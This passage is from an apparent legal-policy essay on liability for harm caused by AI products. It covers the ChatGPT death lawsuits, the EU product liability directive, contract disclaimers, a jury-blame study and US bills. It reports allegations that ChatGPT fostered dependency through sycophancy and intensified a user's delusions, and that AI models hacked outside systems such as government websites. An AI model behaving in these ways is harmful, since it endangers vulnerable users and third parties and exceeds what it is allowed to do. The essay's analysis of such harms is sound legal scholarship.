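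These rulings are procedural, and no reported decision in the proceeding settles whether ChatGPT is a product or how OpenAI's terms affect the claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question on 1 December 2026.

The plaintiffs allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In their petition, they blame features that they say fostered dependency: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. This keeps the case on the design side of Conway's line. In some of the suits a user died, and in others the plaintiff survived and alleges psychological harm. One suit concerns a third party, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified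 his delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI set out its main defences in November 2025, in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It denied causing his death, blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and stated that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards, and told users not to rely on its output. OpenAI cites these terms both for their limits on liability and as evidence of misuse, and comment m would not stop the second use. But misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could foresee it, and a company that offers a free chatbot to the public can expect teenagers to use it.

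Victims of violence have brought similar claims outside the proceeding. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits over a school shooting, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying the attacker with a defective product. To prove negligence, they must show that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. OpenAI disputes such a duty in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

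### Proving that a model's design is defective

California gives these plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raine family argues its case this way. Or they can use the risk-benefit test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its advantages and the cost of a safer one. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states leave that burden on the plaintiff.

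National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that such proof is difficult because nobody can say exactly why a model produced a given reply. But a plaintiff may not need to explain the reply. Suppose an expert runs 1,000 simulated conversations resembling those of a user who died. The released system encourages self-harm in 80 of them. With an added safeguard that ends such conversations, the same system encourages it in five. The comparison would be good evidence that a safer design existed. The developer could reply that the safeguard also cuts off people who are writing fiction or looking for support, and the jury would have to weigh that drawback.

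The plaintiff must also connect the design to the particular death. Chat logs help, but a defendant will point to earlier illness, family circumstances and the person's own decision. Later improvements to the model may also be useful evidence. California state courts let juries in strict liability cases hear about safety changes made after an injury, but federal courts generally exclude them as proof of a defect. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could therefore face different evidence in state and federal courts in the same city.

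A warning does not necessarily excuse a bad design. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a maker that can reasonably design out a danger normally has to do so. A saw maker, for example, cannot replace a blade guard with a warning sticker. Lawyers advising AI companies on the legal site Mondaq write that even when the complaint is only about warnings, the outcome often depends on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were, not just on whether the terms of service contained them. Plaintiffs also argue that a chatbot's warm, human manner undermines a notice that it may be wrong. A warning to the user also does not protect other people whom the user attacks.

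### The European Union's new rules

Directive 2024/2853 lists software as a product, which settles for European law a question that divides American judges. Its recitals include AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under a 1985 directive, though an update that substantially modifies an older system can bring it under the new rules. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals exclude information as such, so a court may still have to distinguish a defective chatbot from bad content.

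The directive covers death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

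Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. An American plaintiff gets broader access to a company's documents before trial but has no comparable presumption.

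Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting or excluding this liability towards the injured person. This protection applies only to losses that the directive covers, which do not include pure economic loss. A breach of privacy or discrimination is also not enough by itself for a claim. The bookkeeping firm could not claim in any case, because only natural persons can.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, so none was late as of 5 December. If a state misses the deadline, injured people normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would depend on how broadly judges could interpret the older national rules.

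### Reaching the model's developer

The company that deals with the injured person often did not build the model. Suppose a robot company builds a developer's model into its delivery robots, and one of them hits a pedestrian. She can sue the robot company as the manufacturer. Under the Third Restatement, she can also hold the developer liable if the model itself was defective and caused her injury, or if the developer substantially participated in integrating the model into the robot and the integration made the robot defective. A developer that only sells access to a sound general-purpose model has a good defence, but that defence is weaker if its engineers helped adapt the model for street use.

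Garcia used this theory against Google. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations that persuaded Conway to let the claim proceed, including that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The case settled before Garcia had to prove these allegations.

In California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A statute known as AB 316 has barred that defence since January 2026 for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. Defendants can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the plaintiff still needs a valid claim.

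People who have lost only money can sometimes sue a vendor under other laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him in more than 100 job applications to different employers. A federal judge allowed claims against Workday in 2024 on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. Both rulings rest on discrimination law, so they would not help the bookkeeping firm.

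Once the victim has a judgment, the companies' contract with each other affects how they divide the bill. Suppose the pedestrian wins $2 million against both companies, in a state where she can collect the full sum from either. If the robot company pays, it may seek a contribution from the developer, but a contract that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $100,000, could leave the robot company with $1.9 million. If the developer pays, it may use an indemnity to demand the whole $2 million from the robot company, though courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's fault.

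The directive produces a similar division in Europe. It makes the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component jointly liable to the victim, and Article 15 protects only the victim. The companies can mostly divide the cost between themselves by contract, and the directive expressly allows a small software firm's customer to waive its right to recover from the firm. But an indemnity helps only if the company that gave it can pay. If the robot company goes bankrupt, the developer has to bear the $2 million itself.

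## Should developers carry the risk?

Suppose an AI tool has a 1% chance each year of causing any one customer a $50,000 loss, an expected loss of $500 a year. The vendor could halve that chance by adding a safeguard that costs $200 per customer per year. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $250 a year, so it is worth having.

If the contract disclaims all liability, customers who understand the risk will pay up to $250 extra for the safeguard, which costs the vendor $200, so the vendor can add it at a profit. Customers who see only a fifth of the risk value it at $50, so the vendor leaves it out. Under strict liability, the vendor expects to pay $500 in compensation without the safeguard. With it, the vendor expects to pay $200 for the safeguard and $250 in compensation, a total of $450, so it adds the safeguard whatever its customers believe.

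If the losses fall on third parties, such as pedestrians, even well-informed customers have no reason to pay for a safeguard unless they might be liable themselves. This strengthens the case for making the vendor pay for those losses.

Customers can also help prevent losses. Suppose the safeguard flags doubtful outputs, and a customer who spends $30 a year checking them prevents 30% of the remaining $250 loss, or $75. If the vendor compensates customers in full, they have less reason to check. Comparative fault, a rule that reduces a victim's damages by the victim's share of the blame, restores that incentive. If a court would put 40% of the blame on a customer who did not check, skipping the check would cost that customer an expected $100, so spending $30 makes sense. But a customer who estimates the risk at a fifth of its true level would put that cost at $20 and still not check.

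The table adds up the yearly cost per customer of the safeguard, the checking and the remaining expected losses, before any legal costs.

| Rule | Customers see the whole risk | Customers see a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclaimer | $405 | $500 |
| Strict liability, full compensation | $450 | $450 |
| Strict liability with comparative fault | $405 | $450 |

On these figures, a disclaimer works as well as any other rule for customers who understand the risk, but worse than any other rule for those who do not.

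### The case for developer liability

The proposals by Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, and Nancy Kim, a law professor, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* would limit vendors' contracts the most. They want courts to apply product liability to all AI systems, tangible or not. They would also extend the Uniform Commercial Code's sales rules to AI products and, where appropriate, to AI services. They want courts to stop treating take-it-or-leave-it terms as contracts and enforce only the parts that license the software and govern its use. Product liability would do little for the bookkeeping firm, which lost only money, but the other two proposals could give it an implied warranty and remove the disclaimer and the cap.

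Fortnow and Kim compare ChatGPT with Google Sheets. Both come "as is", although Sheets rarely miscalculates. If reliable and unreliable products carry the same disclaimer, buyers can't use the terms to tell them apart, so the example's assumption that customers are uninformed is more realistic. Fortnow and Kim want stricter rules for ChatGPT because it generates content of its own and can cause harm that its user never intended. Their examples of its errors date from 2023, but this difference between the products doesn't depend on those examples.

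Newman and Sawicki, who counted the clauses in AI vendors' terms, would void only certain one-sided terms. They doubt better notices would help, since few people read the terms. They also cite research suggesting that voiding a clause is not enough. A vendor loses little by keeping an unenforceable clause, and a customer who believes the clause may give up a valid claim. They therefore suggest penalties, especially for vendors that combine several such clauses.

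In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), the torts scholar Catherine Sharkey starts from American medical devices, which are subject to both federal regulation and product liability. She argues that a system that keeps changing after release can develop faults no regulator could have found beforehand. Lawsuits bring out information about those faults, which regulators can use to improve their rules.

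Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, addresses harms too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes strict liability for harms from dangerous AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. If the same flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that accident would add the missing $990 million to the developer's expected loss. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and American law normally reserves punitive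 damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

### Would contracts or negligence work better?

In *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981), George Priest defended warranty limits by arguing that a warranty assigns each loss to whichever party can prevent or insure against it more cheaply. The maker covers defects in its parts, for example, and the buyer covers damage from unusual use. Limits on coverage also keep careful buyers from paying for careless ones. On this view, a vendor that excludes payroll penalties may simply be leaving them with the customer, which knows its own payroll.

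Priest's theory fits the first column of the table better than the second. It assumes that enough buyers compare terms to make vendors compete over them. It is also better at explaining clauses that divide risk than clauses that exclude nearly everything, and it explains little about third parties, who have no warranty.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned product liability itself in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). For widely sold products, they argued, regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage safety, and victims often have insurance. They estimated legal costs at about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Legal costs could reverse the result in the example. Strict liability saves $50 a year for each uninformed customer. With the safeguard in place, one customer in 200 suffers a loss each year, so the saving is $10,000 per loss.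 If every loss led to a claim with $50,000 in legal fees, strict liability would cost far more than it saved.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They argued that Polinsky and Shavell had underrated the effect of liability on safety, and that lawsuits not only transfer money but also let injured people hold the company that wronged them to account. That accountability matters more to a bereaved parent than to a firm with a tax bill. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker where there is little regulation. In September 2026 AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

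Bryan Choi prefers negligence. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argues that it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems and to whether they acted responsibly. In the example, a negligence rule could lead the vendor to add the same safeguard as strict liability would, because a court that knew the figures would find it careless to omit a $200 precaution that saves $250. The victims would still bear the remaining $250 loss.

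The choice between negligence and strict liability depends partly on what courts can find out. A plaintiff who never learns that a safeguard existed cannot show that the vendor was careless to omit it. Weil also objects that a developer might take every known precaution and still release a system that is too dangerous. In negligence cases, courts tend to ask whether the company took particular precautions, and less often whether it should have released the product at all. Strict liability would make the developer count the remaining risk as a cost, though it would also make a careful developer pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent.

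### What vendors say

Vendors point out that they do not control what users do with a general-purpose system. A user can ignore a warning, give an agent access to the wrong account or use a chatbot for a task it handles badly. Comparative fault partly addresses this objection while leaving the vendor responsible for the design. It works less well if the customer had no practical way to check the output, as with the payroll figures.

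They also argue that low fees cannot support large liabilities. If the example's tool costs $600 a year, strict liability might raise its price to $1,050. But with the disclaimer, an uninformed customer pays $600 and bears an expected loss of $500, for a total of $1,100. A fairer complaint is that a single price makes a firm with two employees subsidise one with 200. Vendors could respond by charging by payroll size or selling a higher liability cap for a higher fee.

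The insurance objection is harder to answer. Traynor assumed that a manufacturer could spread the cost of injuries across its customers. This works for bottles that break one at a time, but a faulty update can affect every customer of an AI tool on the same day. If 10,000 customers each lose $50,000, the total is $500 million. That could bankrupt a small vendor and leave most customers uncompensated, whereas many of them could survive their own losses. A liability cap well above a few months' fees might be a reasonable compromise for commercial losses. It is harder to justify for injuries to third parties, who did not choose the vendor and may not be able to bear the loss.

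Vendors and their allies warn that liability will slow innovation. A developer that pays for all the harm from a product but collects only part of its benefits may hold back something useful. Small companies may also struggle with costs that OpenAI or Google could absorb. But liability also discourages some products whose harms exceed their benefits. Neither side has good figures on how often liability keeps useful AI products off the market and how often it keeps harmful ones off.

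### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Under comparative fault, juries divide the blame, and an AI system complicates this because the law cannot hold it at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share of the blame in an experiment with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

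The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the researchers had made the company's conduct one of the causes.

The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had each given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. On a $100,000 loss, comparative fault would reduce the victim's damages by $25,000 under the third division and by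 $10,000 under the first.

Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 judgments. In 71 of those (73%), some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Much of this shift may be an effect of the arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises every remaining share. After allowing for that, the researchers found extra blame moving to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

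In the last stage, some participants learned of rules under which a small change in the share of fault could greatly change who pays. Few moved their findings across the relevant threshold (10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group). Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. This would help if the AI's share of the fault went to a user who could not pay, but not if it went to the victim. The participants worked alone from short descriptions, while real jurors hear lawyers and deliberate, so the percentages may not carry over to trials.

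### Two bills in Congress

Two bills before the US Congress take opposite sides. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker.

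The bill treats AI systems as products and creates a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects, with strict liability for the last. A plaintiff claiming careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The text is unclear on whether that requirement also applies to strict liability.

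Section 201 would bar developers from using contract language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. The ban would apply to their contracts with deployers and the terms users accept, as well as to deployers' own terms. It would probably cover arbitration clauses and class waivers, but the word "unreasonably" might leave room for some liability caps. A banned clause would be unenforceable, and including one would be grounds for a lawsuit. In cases brought by the US Attorney General, it could also lead to civil penalties, much as Newman and Sawicki recommend.

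The bill also covers "financial or reputational injury", which product liability usually leaves out. This might help the bookkeeping firm, except that the section on who may sue lists government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) three months earlier. It would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or accountant, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the system and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about the system's known limits. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. A developer would lose the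 protection for reckless or wilful misconduct.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office denies that the bill grants "blanket immunity" and argues that professionals remain responsible for their advice. If an accountant used an AI tool to prepare the bookkeeping firm's payroll taxes, the firm could sue the accountant for careless work but could not sue the developer. The accountant apparently could not recover damages from the developer either. The bill relies on the professional to catch errors, which is reasonable when the disclosures show how the tool fails but much less so when the output gives no sign of an error.

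PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* and *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* list both bills as still in committee. The bills will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass them.

### AI agents and state law

In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites, Hawley announced a new bill. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence, and the bill appears to hold developers to a lower standard than the AI LEAD Act. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability instead. Several Republicans at the hearing warned against falling behind China, Roll Call reported. Graham (2026) reported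 the next day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties are the group whose losses customers have least reason to prevent.

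The ChatGPT lawsuits in California rest on state law. A federal statute could also pre-empt (override) that law and end such claims without replacing them. The effect would depend largely on whether the statute overrode only laws written for AI or ordinary tort law as well. A draft Senate bill called the Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on developers and override some state AI rules. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), one of the bill's clauses may preserve much general state law.

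Two later drafts raise the same question. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft that Trahan co-wrote. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers expected it to fail. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September senators discussed another draft, which combined a duty of care with power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Under that plan, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If only an official could enforce the duty, it would not compensate people who were harmed.

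None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the Congress elected in November to seek stricter rules, which would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. States are writing their own rules. Nguyen and colleagues note that a Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 divides fault between developers and deployers when automated decisions lead to certain discrimination claims.

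### The European split

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 holds software makers strictly liable for injuries and some other losses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including some for losses that product liability doesn't cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

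The European Parliament debated that decision on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and gives injured people no general right to compensation. The debate did not revive the directive, so Europeans whose losses fall outside the product liability rules must still rely on contract, national tort law or specific statutes such as those on privacy and discrimination.
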